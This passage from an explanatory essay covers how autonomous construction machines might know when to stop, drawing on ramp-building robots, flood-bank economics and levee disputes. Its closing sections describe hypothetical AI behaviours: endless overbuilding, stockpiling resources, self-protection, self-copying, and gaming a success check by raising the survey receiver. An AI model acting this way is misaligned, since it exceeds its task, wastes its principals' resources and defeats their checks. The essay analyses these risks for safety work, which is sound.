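Napp and Nagpal don't give a value for *v*, but one is easy to find for level ground in front of a vertical wall. In side view, older deposits rise no faster than *K*<sub>D</sub> and the new one falls at *K*<sub>D</sub>, so the new material extends at least *ε*/(2*K*<sub>D</sub>) from its peak on the side away from the wall. The new deposit therefore includes a triangle with an area of at least *ε*²/(4*K*<sub>D</sub>). With *ε* = 10 cm and *K*<sub>D</sub> = 1.5, this is about 0.0017 m². The ramp to a 3 m wall has 9 m² under its envelope, so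 the robot makes at most 5,400 deposits. It would normally need far fewer, because most deposits can be larger than the minimum, but a supervisor could use even this loose bound to detect that something has gone wrong.

The proof works for any number of robots and any order of deposits. In simulations, Napp and Nagpal used a stretch of ground 2 units long, with *K* = 0.5, *K*<sub>D</sub> = 1.5 and *ε* = 0.05. The ramp took 85 deposits when the program picked the places at random. The ramp took 208 when a simulated robot had to drive to each place, because the limits on movement and deposit height made the deposits smaller. In another simulation, each robot carried enough for 25 deposits and signalled to the next when it ran out, but the total number of deposits still depended on the ramp.

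### What height costs

A ramp of slope *K* to a height *H* is *H*/*K* long, so its side profile is a triangle of area *H*²/(2*K*). At a slope of 0.5, this is *H*². The table uses a ramp 4 m wide with vertical sides, which understates the volume for loose soil.

| Height | Length of ramp | Side profile | Volume at 4 m wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2 m | 1 m² | 4 m³ |
| 3 m | 6 m | 9 m² | 36 m³ |
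| 5 m | 10 m | 25 m² | 100 m³ |
| 6 m | 12 m | 36 m² | 144 m³ |

A ramp 6 m high takes four times as much material as one 3 m high. The sixth metre alone adds 11 m² to the profile, more than the whole profile of the 3 m ramp. If the ramp has to surround a single high point, such as a post, it becomes a cone, and the material needed grows even faster with height. At the same slope, a cone 3 m high contains about 113 m³ and one 6 m high about 905 m³.

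Building higher also takes more ground. *Reaching New Heights in Multi-Agent Collective Construction* (2024), which studies TERMES-like builders, notes that a builder on a simple ramp gains one block of height per step. The paper's own ramps have a branching footprint instead of a single path, which lowers their maximum height. Limiting the area a machine may use would therefore limit how high it can climb, though a ramp that doubles back can get higher than a straight one.

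### From a ramp to a flood bank

The ramp rule cannot raise an embankment unless someone supplies a target, because the envelope is never higher than the highest point of the original ground. In *Robotic Construction of Arbitrary Shapes with Amorphous Materials*, Napp and Nagpal add a target, using a dam-like shape as an example. Robots that know their position deposit material wherever the surface is more than *ε*/2 below the target, and stop each deposit at *ε*/2 above the target. If the target's sides are too steep to climb, the robots treat the target as an obstacle and build ramps over it. Napp and Nagpal prove upper and lower bounds for the finished surface, but the upper bound includes ramps outside the target shape.

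Those ramps could take more soil than the council's whole order of 2,600 m³. The sides of the town's 3 m bank have a slope of 0.5, so a machine that can climb 0.5 needs no ramp. A machine that can climb only 0.25, and that makes both sides climbable along the full 200 m, would add 18 m² to the cross-section, or 3,600 m³ of soil. A single ramp 4 m wide on one side would add only 36 m³. Either bank would pass a completion test that measured only the crest.

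The robots can also work without knowing their position. A program places tall markers on the site beforehand, and the robots treat each one as an obstacle that needs a ramp. Together, the ramps approximate the target, although no robot has a copy of it. At a flood site, however, a tree trunk left upright by the water would look much like a marker.

### Would the proof hold at a flood site?

The proof that building ends fails if the ramp erodes, because it relies on the unfilled volume shrinking with every deposit. As with the town's bank, the work may never finish if the river removes soil as fast as the robot adds it. The height limit still holds because erosion doesn't create new high points, so an eroding ramp can use unlimited soil without getting taller than planned.

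Settlement has a similar effect, which physical robots have already encountered. In *Autonomous Multi-Material Construction with a Heterogeneous Robot Team* (Saboia da Silva, Thangavelu and Napp, 2019), one robot placed bean bags and another placed foam blocks, taking turns to build a way up to a platform. The bags compacted as the robots drove over them, so the robots added more. In one run they placed 125 pieces in 164 attempts, and the three largest compactions came at attempts 4, 65 and 143, so large compactions were still occurring late in the job. On another terrain, an undisturbed run took 49 bags, and a run in which people added, removed and shifted bags took 98. This is only one run of each, but it shows that repair can double the material needed for the same goal.

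In seven of the eight runs, the robots reached the platform. The other run failed on flat ground, where foam blocks slid about under the wheels, and the robots had placed 81 pieces by the end. The program's loop ends only when the robot reaches its target, and the supply of material was unlimited, so a person presumably ended the run. On a real site, a machine with this program could continue until its supply ran out.

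If deposits are inaccurate, the ceiling may not hold. Napp and Nagpal allow for some error in a deposit's shape, place and volume, provided that the deposit fits between two cones less than *ε* apart. A larger error can leave a lump above the envelope, and the lump then needs its own ramp. An excess of 10 cm at the top of a 3 m ramp increases the profile's area from 9 to 9.61 m². A single increase of this size is small, but if the corrective deposits also overshoot, each correction can require another, and the proof no longer guarantees that building ends.

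Limited vision is less of a problem. Saboia da Silva and colleagues prove that an envelope calculated from part of the site never rises above the envelope for the whole site. A robot that sees less is therefore allowed to build less until it can see more.

A target that follows the water also removes the guarantee that building ends, because the proof covers a fixed target and this one changes each time the water rises. A maximum height would restore the guarantee. Even if the target then rose and fell many times, the robots would never need more material than the highest permitted shape requires, as long as nothing washed away and they left earlier deposits in place. Without a maximum, each additional metre of height takes more material than the last.

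### Planners that choose the structure

The TERMES user draws the staircase, and the ramp rule produces only ramps. Other systems search among possible structures and select one according to how their designers defined a good solution.

*Optimal Structure Synthesis for Environment Augmenting Robots* (Tosun, Sung and colleagues, 2018) defines the optimal structure as the one that uses the fewest blocks. The planner takes a height map and divides it into regions that the robot cannot move between. At the cliffs between regions, it finds the ramp that fits and uses the fewest blocks. It then searches for the set of ramps that connects every region with the fewest blocks in total, without the ramps colliding or cutting a region in two. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, but the planner handled maps of real rooms in about a minute or less.

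In one test, the robot had to be able to reach every surface of a table and chair. With the chair pulled out, the best solution used 17 blocks and treated the seat as a step up to the table. With the chair pushed in, there was no room for ramps on the seat, and the best solution needed 46 blocks. Those 46 blocks would also have worked with the chair pulled out, so a planner that accepted any working solution could have used nearly three times as many blocks as necessary. Interrupting the search can also lead to extra blocks, because the planner then returns the best solution found so far.

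A planner that minimises blocks can still build unnecessary structures if its goal is too broad. One of the ramps in the 17-block solution led from the table to the top of the chair back. If the robot only needed to reach the table, that ramp was unnecessary. Tosun and colleagues note that they could easily adapt the method to connect just two chosen regions.

Thangavelu and Napp's *Design and Simulation of a Multi-robot Architecture for Large-scale Construction Projects* describes a planner that adds up the cost of travel so far, the cost of construction multiplied by a weight *α*, and an estimate of the distance left. The robots take a detour to save material when *α* is high, and ignore how much they have to build when it is zero. In simulation, teams of one to twelve robots built a 21.3 m path across a model of a Martian canyon using about 580 m³ of material, or 27 m³ per metre, roughly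 twice the 13 m³ per metre in the town's order. Larger teams finished sooner, up to about nine robots, but used about the same amount of material.

The robots also levelled a building site in simulation. Thangavelu and Napp expect that on loose gravel or sand, robots that kept crossing the site "would repair and maintain the flat terrain". Such repair would be useful on a busy site, but it would make levelling a maintenance goal.

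*Making Infeasible Tasks Feasible* (Kalluraya and Kantaros, 2026) presents BRiDGE, one of two planners from 2026 with firmer limits. BRiDGE decides which blocks a robot should move, where to put them and in what order. In one example, the robot can climb 1 unit and has to get from the ground to a surface at 3 units. It carries a 1-unit block on to an intermediate surface at 1 unit, climbs on the block and steps up to the goal. The number of blocks is fixed, and blocks may stand only on fixed surfaces, not on each other. So with 1-unit blocks, the robot cannot bridge a rise of more than 2 units between fixed surfaces, however many blocks it has. The plan ends once the goal is reachable.

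BRiDGE searches for a workable plan, not necessarily the shortest one. If a solution exists, the probability of finding it approaches one as the search continues. This guarantee provides no point at which to abandon an impossible task, so the search needs its own time limit, separate from any limit on construction.

*Learning to Build* (2026) limits the number of blocks a robot can place, whereas the bean-bag robots had no comparable limit. In its two-dimensional simulation, a robot without a blueprint places blocks to connect the ground to a set of target points. The run succeeds when the structure reaches all the targets, and fails if the robot places the maximum number of blocks without reaching them all.

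In the most cautious arrangement, people still choose the support. *PoliMop* (Fassbind, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot an ordered list of tasks, such as placing a plank across a gap, and the planner finds a route that uses the plank. The robot can't add a second plank, because the list doesn't include one. Fassbind and colleagues hope that robots will eventually modify their surroundings deliberately to complete a task. The machine would then decide how many planks to use.

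## How high should a flood barrier be?

The council's figure of 3 m came from flood engineers, who had to choose from an unlimited range of heights. Engineers used to build each dike to withstand the highest flood observed there, as the Dutch mathematician van Dantzig recalled in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956). That rule gives a definite height to stop at, but the next flood may be higher. In February 1953 the North Sea rose far above any level known in Dutch history, broke the dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people.

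By then engineers had begun to describe floods by their exceedance probability, the chance that the water will rise above a given height at least once in a year. At Hook of Holland, on the Dutch coast, this chance halves with every 25 cm of added height, according to the estimate that van Dantzig used. The records showed no sign of a maximum water level, so a dike of any height leaves some chance of a flood.

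### A design flood and a margin above it

Engineers can set the height by choosing a design flood, the largest flood the barrier has to hold back, and accepting the risk from anything larger. They then add freeboard, a margin between the water level in the design flood and the crest, to allow for waves, debris and errors in the estimate.

In the United States, the usual design flood is the "base flood", a level that the water has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding in any year. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) sets the requirements a levee must meet before the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) will show the land behind it as protected on flood-insurance maps. This section was still listed in July 2026 in CustomsMobile's online copy of the regulations, *Identification and Mapping of Special Hazard Areas*. The crest of a river levee must be at least 3 ft (0.91 m) above the base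 flood, with another foot near bridges and other places that constrict the flow, and an extra half-foot at the upstream end. FEMA occasionally accepts less if engineers can justify it, but never less than 2 ft. The 3 ft minimum is a rule of thumb, which an older federal insurance policy, in a volume from the National Academies, attributes to long experience of which levees had succeeded or failed.

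Suppose the river has a 1% chance each year of rising above the town's existing 2 m bank. The base flood then reaches 2 m, and the US rule would require a crest at 2.91 m, just below the council's 3 m.

This rule makes a good completion test because a surveyor can check the height. It also requires engineers to show that the levee will keep its freeboard as the soil settles and that currents, waves and seepage won't make it fail, which a survey of the crest can't establish. But the freeboard is only a minimum, so a 6 m bank would pass too, and something else must stop the machine from building higher. The rule also requires the same 3 ft for a hamlet and a city, regardless of what a flood would destroy.

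### Weighing height against flood losses

After the 1953 flood, the Dutch government's Delta Commission asked van Dantzig how high the dikes should be. He treated this as an economic decision, in which height is worth adding until the next centimetre costs more than the flood losses it prevents.

Let *k* be the cost of raising the whole bank by a metre, so a raise of *X* metres costs *kX*. Starting work also has a fixed cost, which affects whether to build but not how high.

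Now let *p* be the yearly chance of a flood at the present height and *V* the damage a flood would do. A raise reduces the chance to *p*e<sup>−*aX*</sup>, where *a* measures how quickly the chance falls with height. The expected loss each year is therefore *pV*e<sup>−*aX*</sup>. To put a single price on all future years, van Dantzig imagined a fund that pays for the losses out of its interest. At an interest or discount rate *d*, a fund of *L* earns *dL* a year, so it has to contain (*pV*/*d*)e<sup>−*aX*</sup>. The best raise minimises

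*kX* + (*pV*/*d*)e<sup>−*aX*</sup>.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*k* = (*apV*/*d*)e<sup>−*aX*</sup>.

The left side is the cost of building per extra metre, and the right side is the rate at which extra height reduces the expected losses. Solving for *X* gives

*X* = (1/*a*) ln(*apV*/(*dk*)).

This is the only minimum, because building costs rise in a straight line while each additional metre prevents less damage than the one before.

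The figures for the town are invented: *p* = 0.01, *V* = 50 million euros, *d* = 0.04, *a* = 3 per metre and *k* = 2 million euros per metre. Then *apV*/(*dk*) is 18.75, its logarithm is 2.93, and the best raise is about 0.98 m. The council would round this to 1 m, which gives the 3 m crest.

| Raise | Building cost (million euros) | Expected flood losses (million euros) | Total (million euros) |
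|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 | 12.50 | 12.50 |
| 0.5 m | 1.00 | 2.79 | 3.79 |
| 0.98 m | 1.96 | 0.66 | 2.62 |
| 1.5 m | 3.00 | 0.14 | 3.14 |
| 2 m | 4.00 | 0.03 | 4.03 |

The first metre costs 2 million euros and prevents losses of 11.9 million. The second costs the same and prevents only 0.6 million.

The yearly chance of a flood after the best raise is *dk*/(*aV*), or about 1 in 1,900. This does not depend on the original chance *p*, so if the machine repeats the calculation on the finished bank, it gets a raise of zero and stays stopped as long as the other inputs stay the same.

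Unlike the freeboard rule, the formula accounts for how much damage a flood would do. The best raise is 1.74 m if that damage would be 500 million euros, and 0.21 m if it would be 5 million.

Van Dantzig pointed out that cost rises linearly with height only for small raises, because a higher dike needs a broader base. On the town's bank, the first metre takes 2,600 m³ of soil and the second takes 3,400 m³. If cost is proportional to soil volume, and the first metre still costs 2 million euros, the best raise falls from 0.98 m to 0.94 m. The linear estimate is therefore accurate enough here, but it would be misleading for a raise of several metres.

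### When height costs nothing

The formula gives a stopping height only because building higher costs money. If soil, land and time cost nothing, *k* is zero and the total is just (*pV*/*d*)e<sup>−*aX*</sup>, which gets smaller with every centimetre and has no minimum, so the machine would calculate that it should never stop. The council's third order, to make the town as safe as possible, has the same effect because it leaves out *kX*. The best height also has no limit if the council treats a flood as infinitely bad, or gives losses in the distant future the same weight as losses today.

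A price that is too low does much less harm. Because of the logarithm, making *k* ten times smaller adds only 77 cm to the town's best raise. At 20,000 euros per metre, a hundredth of the original price, the best raise is 2.5 m. At 2 euros per metre it is 5.6 m, which would take about 24,700 m³ of soil, more than nine times the council's order. So a rough price for material is far better than none, but it doesn't replace a maximum height.

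### Raising Dutch dikes in steps

Van Dantzig estimated that Dutch dikes were sinking relative to the sea by about 0.7 m a century, so a dike built to the best height would not stay there. He assumed that people would periodically restore the lost height. In his solution, each round of work returns the chance of flooding to the same value. Eijgenraam called this solution "both incomplete and wrong" in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*.

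The objection concerns economic growth. If the town becomes twice as rich, a flood does twice the damage, so the expected loss doubles even if the chance of a flood stays the same. Eijgenraam argues in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* that, under some conditions, the expected yearly loss should stay within a constant range. The chance of a flood then has to fall as wealth grows. The town's calculation avoids the problem only because it holds the damage constant.

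The later Dutch model covers when to build as well as how high. In *A mixed integer non-linear optimization approach to optimize dike heights*, Brekelmans, Roos and colleagues (2014) assume that the water level and the potential damage increase every year. Each raise has a fixed cost and a cost per centimetre, and both increase with the height of the dike. The cheapest plan is to raise the dike, wait until the expected losses justify another raise, and repeat. For a uniform dike, *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention* shows that this plan is periodic. In one example from Brekelmans and colleagues, the raises come after 68, 156 and 244 years. The first reduces the yearly chance of a flood from about 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 15,000, and the third reduces it from 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 345,000.

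The long waits between raises depend on the fixed cost of starting work. Van Dantzig dismissed continuous renewal as technically impossible because nobody can raise a dike by a few millimetres each year. An autonomous machine stationed beside the bank might come close to this. Its fixed cost would be almost zero, so small, frequent raises would be optimal under the model. A machine could therefore follow a sensible economic calculation and still work every year, much like one with a maintenance goal. The council has to state when work may start again if it wants the machine to leave between jobs.

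Dutch standards provide such a trigger. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (Eijgenraam et al., 2014) gives the example of Voorne-Putten, near Rotterdam, where the legal standard was a flood chance of 1 in 4,000 a year. The paper recommended a standard of 1 in 10,000. The first raise would bring the chance down to about 1 in 20,000, so the dike could deteriorate for some time before it failed the test against that standard. Failing the test starts the next round of work, early enough to allow for the 15 to 25 years that large projects take.

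The calculation also prevented much unnecessary building. In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended making every standard ten times stricter, at an estimated cost of 11.5 billion euros. Eijgenraam and colleagues found that only three regions needed stricter standards, which would cost 3.7 billion euros. The government accepted this in 2012, and the committee's chairman later agreed. At the time, the legal standards ranged from 1 in 1,250 a year along the upper Rhine and Meuse to 1 in 10,000 a year for the most important coastal areas. The government planned to have new standards in force by 2017, so these figures are not a guide to current Dutch law.

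### Where the water goes

Van Dantzig's formula counts only losses behind the dike, but a levee also sends water elsewhere by keeping the river off land where it would otherwise spread. Scientific American's *Levees and the illusion of Flood Control* compares levees to a nozzle because they narrow the river, and some of the flood backs up behind the narrow stretch.

Levee height has caused a long dispute on the upper Mississippi. According to Claims Journal (2018), the Sny Island Levee District in Illinois has a 60-mile levee system that protects about 115,000 acres of farmland. During a flood in 2008, the district raised its levees at least two feet above the forecast peak. MPR News' *Levees make Mississippi River floods worse but we keep building them* (2018) reports that the district then left the extra sand in place to protect against the next flood, which violated federal height limits.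 In 2015 the US Army Corps of Engineers, which regulates the levees, announced it would withhold maintenance funds.

Other districts besides the Sny also overbuilt their levees. The Corps surveyed 205 miles of levees in the region and found 80 miles that were 2 to 4 ft higher than it had authorised, according to ProPublica's *New model shows towns on the wrong side of an Illinois levee*. People built these levees, but a machine could produce the same result if it raised a barrier as the forecast rose and had no instruction to lower it afterwards.

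Jonathan Remo, a flood researcher for the environmental group American Rivers, used a Corps computer model to simulate a flood as large as the one in 1993 with both the authorised and the actual levee heights. With the actual heights, some land behind the Sny levees avoided more than 16 ft (4.9 m) of water, while parts of the Missouri side had up to 1.7 ft (0.5 m) more than in 1993. A Sny commissioner told ProPublica that the model was "merely an educated guess" and less useful than the river's actual flood history. The Corps had not run such a comparison, but confirmed that it was one of the model's intended uses.

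*Modeling residual flood risk behind levees, Upper Mississippi River* examined the whole Sny levee system rather than just the unauthorised height. It estimated that the levees prevent at least $51.1 million of damage a year, but raise flood levels by 1.2 to 1.5 m on average and by up to 2.4 m in places. UC Davis reports that up to a third of the homes behind the levees faced a higher flood risk than they would have without them, because a levee failure is so destructive.

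The neighbours may respond by building higher. A former mayor of Hannibal, a Missouri town with its own flood wall, told ProPublica that he wanted a taller wall to keep up with the surrounding levees. Two machines on opposite banks could also keep responding to each other if each had to keep its barrier a fixed distance above the river's peak. Suppose each metre added on one bank raises the water at the other by half a metre. If the first machine adds 1 m, the second adds 0.5 m, the first adds another 0.25 m, and so on. The additions shrink until the barriers are 1.33 m and 0.67 m higher. If each added metre raised the water opposite by a full metre, the machines would never stop building.

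The council could add the neighbours' losses to the price of building. If each metre of height causes them 1 million euros of expected losses, the effective price rises from 2 to 3 million euros per metre and the best raise falls by only 14 cm, to 0.84 m. The neighbours still bear the losses unless somebody compensates them. A fixed limit on how far the levee may raise water elsewhere protects them more reliably than this kind of penalty on side effects. US rules include such a limit for communities that want to redraw a floodway, the part of the river corridor that they keep clear for floods. The council could also build the levee further from the river. ProPublica's *To See How Levees Increase Flooding, We Built Our Own* describes this as common in the Netherlands but rare in the United States.

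A maximum height can conflict with a minimum. In a statement to the U.S. House of Representatives (2023), the member for Illinois's 15th district complained that levee districts had to build higher to keep their 100-year flood accreditation, but that the Corps was denying them permits. The member added that losing accreditation can halve the value of the land. The town's machine could face a similar conflict if a new estimate put the base flood at 2.3 m. The US freeboard rule would then require a crest of 3.21 m, which would exceed a 3 m maximum.

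### Deaths, fairness and a changing climate

The formula requires a figure for *V*, which van Dantzig did not think could be fully calculated. As a trial, he doubled the material losses to account for deaths. For the 1953 flood, which caused losses of 1.5 to 2 billion guilders and about 1,800 deaths, this adds roughly a million guilders per death. Van Dantzig's paper gives only about 100,000, apparently because of an arithmetic slip. He considered even that far more than any generally acceptable norm, but found that smaller sums would barely change the height of the dikes. He concluded that the responsible authorities, not scientists, had to choose the factor.

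Researchers later asked people in flood-prone parts of the Netherlands how much they would pay to reduce the risk. Eijgenraam and colleagues report that this survey put the value of preventing one death at about 6 million euros for floods, compared with 2.5 million for road accidents. If a flood in the town would kill ten people, counting those deaths adds 26 cm to the best raise at the higher value and 14 cm at the lower.

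The formula also gives more protection to places where a flood would cause greater losses. This is efficient, but people in a poor district may not consider it fair. Eijgenraam and colleagues acknowledge a "massive trade-off between efficiency and equity", and the Dutch government asked for a minimum level of protection everywhere within each protected area.

Uncertainty about the inputs can change the height substantially. In the Dutch study, the 80% confidence interval around a standard of 1 in 2,000 ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. For the town, that fivefold range corresponds to 54 cm of embankment. Van Dantzig found that reasonable estimates led to a dike height of about 6 m, while the most pessimistic value for every input gave 6.73 m. A machine told to allow for the worst case would build to the higher figure, and higher still if nobody limited how pessimistic its assumptions could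 be.

Both heights refer to the water level at which the dike may break, which can be lower than its crest. TU Delft's *Economic Optimization Example* notes that van Dantzig's approach considers only water coming over the top. If the town's bank is likely to fail because water seeps underneath it, using the formula can lead to extra height that does little to prevent a flood.

Climate change alters the chance of flooding. A 2022 US law, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires the Army to re-estimate flood chances periodically for the upper Mississippi. On the town's figures, a 0.7 m rise in the river's flood levels over a century would increase the yearly flood chance from about 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 230. Under the formula that set the stopping height at 3 m, the machine would then have to resume building.

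## Why might a machine with a clear target keep going?

A new flood forecast or a changing climate could change the target and send the town's machine back to work. But the machine might also keep working towards a fixed target, because no survey can establish with certainty that the bank is 3 m high. AI safety researchers have studied this problem mostly through thought experiments about machines far more capable than an excavator.

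### The broom and the cauldron

In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom goes on pouring after the cauldron is full. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, imagines the broom as a computer program. Nate Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe. His program gives each outcome a score, or utility:

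- 1 if the cauldron is full;
- 0 if the cauldron is empty.

The program predicts the average score for each action available to the broom and carries out the best one it can find. This makes the broom roughly an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value.

The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, with nothing extra for a second cauldronful, so its expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full. If that probability is 99.9% and the broom has water to spare, another bucket might still raise it slightly, for example because the cauldron might have a leak. So although the goal seems modest, there is no limit to the work the broom can do to bring its expected score closer to the maximum of 1.

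The score also leaves out other things Mickey cares about, such as a dry workshop. If the broom lost 10 points for flooding the floor, it would put the bucket down as soon as the risk of a flood outweighed the tiny gain in certainty. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often push the others to extreme values. The council's order mentions the height of the crest but not the size of the soil pit, the hours of noise or the condition of the footpath.

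Soares's talk drew on *AI Alignment* (2016), an earlier talk by his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky that used the same broom example. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a film is not evidence, but thought the outcome plausible for a machine with that score. He also cited the scene where Mickey tries to stop the broom and ends up with many brooms. A maximiser could copy itself without being told to, because having a second broom in case something happens to the first makes a full cauldron slightly more likely.

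### Paperclips and resources

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He is known for the example of an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible. Asking for exactly one million paperclips doesn't solve the problem, because the AI can never completely rule out that it miscounted or that its memory of making them is false. Continuing to check therefore always has a slightly higher expected value than halting, and more computers would let it check more thoroughly. Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, makes the same point with only ten paperclips.

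Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as an AI whose goal penalises very wide effects on the world. He was also considering a superintelligence with a decisive advantage over every other intelligence, according to an article from the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. The town's machine could not have nearly that much power. It has the same reason to continue, but it would run out of soil or money long before it threatened anyone outside the valley.

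The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves. These are instrumental goals, which a machine pursues only because they help it achieve something else. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* summarises Omohundro's claim as "an agent with a goal is likely to pursue power". Soares illustrates self-protection with another example from Russell, in which a robot sent to fetch milk takes the safer of two roads to the supermarket. Nobody told the robot to protect itself, but it cannot bring back the milk if it is destroyed.

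A flood-barrier machine might keep extra fuel and spare soil and park above the flood line, as a sensible contractor would. Omohundro's argument gives a reason to expect some stockpiling, but the amount depends on how much the next load of soil improves the chance of success and on the resources the machine must use to get it.

### How much higher would the machine build?

Suppose the machine's goal gives it a value of 1 if the true height of the bank is at least 3 m, and 0 otherwise. It measures the height with a standard error of 0.1 m, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It has no other information about the height. If the survey reads *m* metres, the chance that the bank is high enough is

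Φ((*m* − 3)/0.1),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard errors above its centre.

| Measured height | Chance of success | Gain from the last 10 cm, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 50% | |
| 3.1 m | 84% | 34 |
| 3.2 m | 97.7% | 13.6 |
| 3.3 m | 99.87% | 2.1 |
| 3.4 m | 99.997% | 0.13 |
| 3.5 m | 99.99997% | 0.003 |

A reading of exactly 3.0 m leaves an even chance that the bank is too low, so some extra height is reasonable. But the chance that the bank is high enough never reaches 100%, so if the machine has no penalty for using soil, every additional centimetre is an improvement. A real program might stop by accident, because ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds this chance to 1 at about 3.83 m. A program that tracked the chance of failure instead would keep registering improvements until the bank was nearly 7 m high.

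Now charge the machine *c* units of value for each metre of height. At *c* = 0.01, it would give up one percentage point of success to save a metre. It maximises

Φ((*m* − 3)/*σ*) − *cm*,

where *σ* is the standard error. The best height is where the gain from a little more soil equals its price:

*m* = 3 + *σ*√(2 ln(1/(*cσ*√(2π)))).

With *σ* = 0.1 m and *c* = 0.01 units per metre, the machine stops at about 3.35 m. If *c* is a hundred times lower, at 0.0001, it stops at about 3.46 m. The town's embankment holds 5,400 m³ of soil at 3 m, and these heights take roughly 1,100 and 1,500 m³ more. The extra soil is a lot compared with the 2,600 m³ needed to raise the old bank from 2 m to 3 m, but it is finite, and most of it is due to the poor survey equipment.

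Cutting the price a hundredfold adds only 11 cm of height here, compared with about 1.5 m under van Dantzig's formula. The chance that a survey is badly wrong falls much faster with height than the chance of an extreme flood does. So even a very small cost firmly limits overbuilding caused by ordinary measurement error.

Rare blunders can raise that limit. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that somebody entered the wrong reference height, which would increase the standard error to 1 m. With a penalty of 0.01 units per metre, the machine still stops at about 3.35 m, because guarding against such an unlikely mistake isn't worth the extra soil. At 0.0001 units, it continues to about 4.66 m, and the bank contains about 11,500 m³ of soil, more than twice as much as a 3 m bank. The penalty therefore has to be high enough to outweigh unlikely errors as well as ordinary ones. Bostrom's doubts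 about false memories are an extreme case of the same problem, though extra height would do little to resolve them.

### Actions that nobody priced

A penalty on height doesn't discourage the machine from improving its chances in other ways, most obviously by surveying again. If the errors in separate surveys are independent, the average of 100 surveys has a standard error of 1 cm instead of 10 cm. With a penalty of 0.01 units per metre of height, the machine can then stop at about 3.04 m, saving roughly 960 m³ of soil, which should please the council. But if surveys carry no penalty, the machine scores higher still by taking 10,000 of them, which lets it lower the bank by a further 4 cm, and then a million, so it may never finish measuring. Repetition also doesn't correct an error that all the surveys share, such as a wrong reference height, so the machine would have reason to buy another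 receiver or look for a second reference mark.

Spare soil is useful if the machine later discovers that the crest is low. A fence would keep walkers from wearing the crest down. If the machine can place orders, a second machine on standby would cover the chance of a breakdown. Staying at the bank when the council needs it elsewhere might also improve the machine's chance of success. Once the bank is measured at 3.35 m, all these precautions together can raise that chance by less than 0.03 percentage points. If nothing in the machine's objective counts against them, even that small gain is enough to justify them.

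The wording of the goal affects how much guards and reserves are worth. If the bank only has to reach 3 m once, guarding it matters only in the unlikely case that it has not yet reached that height. If the bank has to be at 3 m next year or in every future year, guards and reserves are much more valuable because the bank can settle and erode. An order to "have it at 3 m" therefore gives the machine a stronger reason to stockpile than an order to "raise it to 3 m".

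The council could avoid the uncertainty by defining success as a reading of 3.00 m on the receiver, because the machine can be almost certain of what the receiver reads. But the machine could then succeed by putting the receiver on a box. Soares describes another way an apparently limited task can become open-ended. The main program may have a limited goal while one of its components maximises something else, such as the efficient use of memory. At the embankment, a component that minimises delays could keep ordering soil so that the trucks never have to wait.

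These actions are harder to control than extra height because somebody has to think of each one before setting a penalty for it. The council can measure a bank that is too high, but it may not notice the spare parts, reserved trucks or repeated surveys until the bill arrives.

### Would "good enough" be safer?

A satisficer accepts any option that meets a set threshold. Suppose the town's machine accepts any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. A measured height of 3.24 m passes, so the machine doesn't have to build any higher. This removes the reason for the endless improvements, but it doesn't make the machine choose a modest plan.

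If the machine considers heights up to 5 m in steps of 1 cm, 177 heights pass, from 3.24 m to 5.00 m. A plain satisficer does not rank them. If it picks one at random, the average height is 4.12 m, and 154 of the 177 options are higher than the 3.46 m bank that the maximiser built when soil was almost free. A program that tried the lowest heights first would choose 3.24 m. The search order would then limit the height, and a later software update could change that order without changing the threshold.

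The same problem applies to more elaborate plans. "Build to 3.24 m and drive to the depot" passes the test, but so does "buy the neighbouring farm, build three banks and guard them", and so does handing the job to a second machine that maximises the chance of success. The threshold also doesn't require the machine to stop once the bank is finished. At 3.24 m, doing nothing more gives a 99.2% chance of success and adding another metre gives a higher one, so both pass.

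If the council sets the threshold at certainty, no plan can meet it, and the machine may search forever for a better one. A program that stops searching because it runs out of computing time isn't a satisficer either. Soares's broom, for example, picks the best action it can find with the resources it has, so a faster computer would let it find more extreme plans.

Satisficing helps if the available plans are all modest. A machine that can choose only between 3.24 m and 3.30 m will do no harm with either. Without such a restriction, the council also needs the machine to prefer smaller plans, which a plain satisficer doesn't do.

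### Do real robots maximise anything?

Existing construction robots don't maximise expected utility. The driverless rollers and TERMES robots follow finite plans and don't calculate the probability of success. TERMES robots keep circulating after the wall is finished, but not because they are uncertain about its height.

Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently advanced agent will behave as if it had a utility function. He imagines someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. This person could spend a fortune on taxis and keep returning to the same city. An agent without such inconsistencies makes choices that fit a consistent set of scores and probabilities.

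Even if every advanced machine has some utility function, that function may give its highest score to stopping. For example, a roller that makes eight passes and then parks has no circular preferences, and a utility function that gives 1 to "eight passes, then parked" and 0 to everything else describes it perfectly. The roller does not have to maximise the probability that the soil is dense enough.

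A better reason to expect outcome-driven machines is the work people want them to do. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*, compare giving somebody exact instructions for baking a cake with asking for a cake and letting them work out the steps. The second request is more "outcome-oriented". They argue that when nobody knows the steps in advance, as in curing cancer, an AI has to choose its actions for their results and keep finding ways around new obstacles. They also say AIs can be useful and safe on easier tasks, such as writing relatively simple code.

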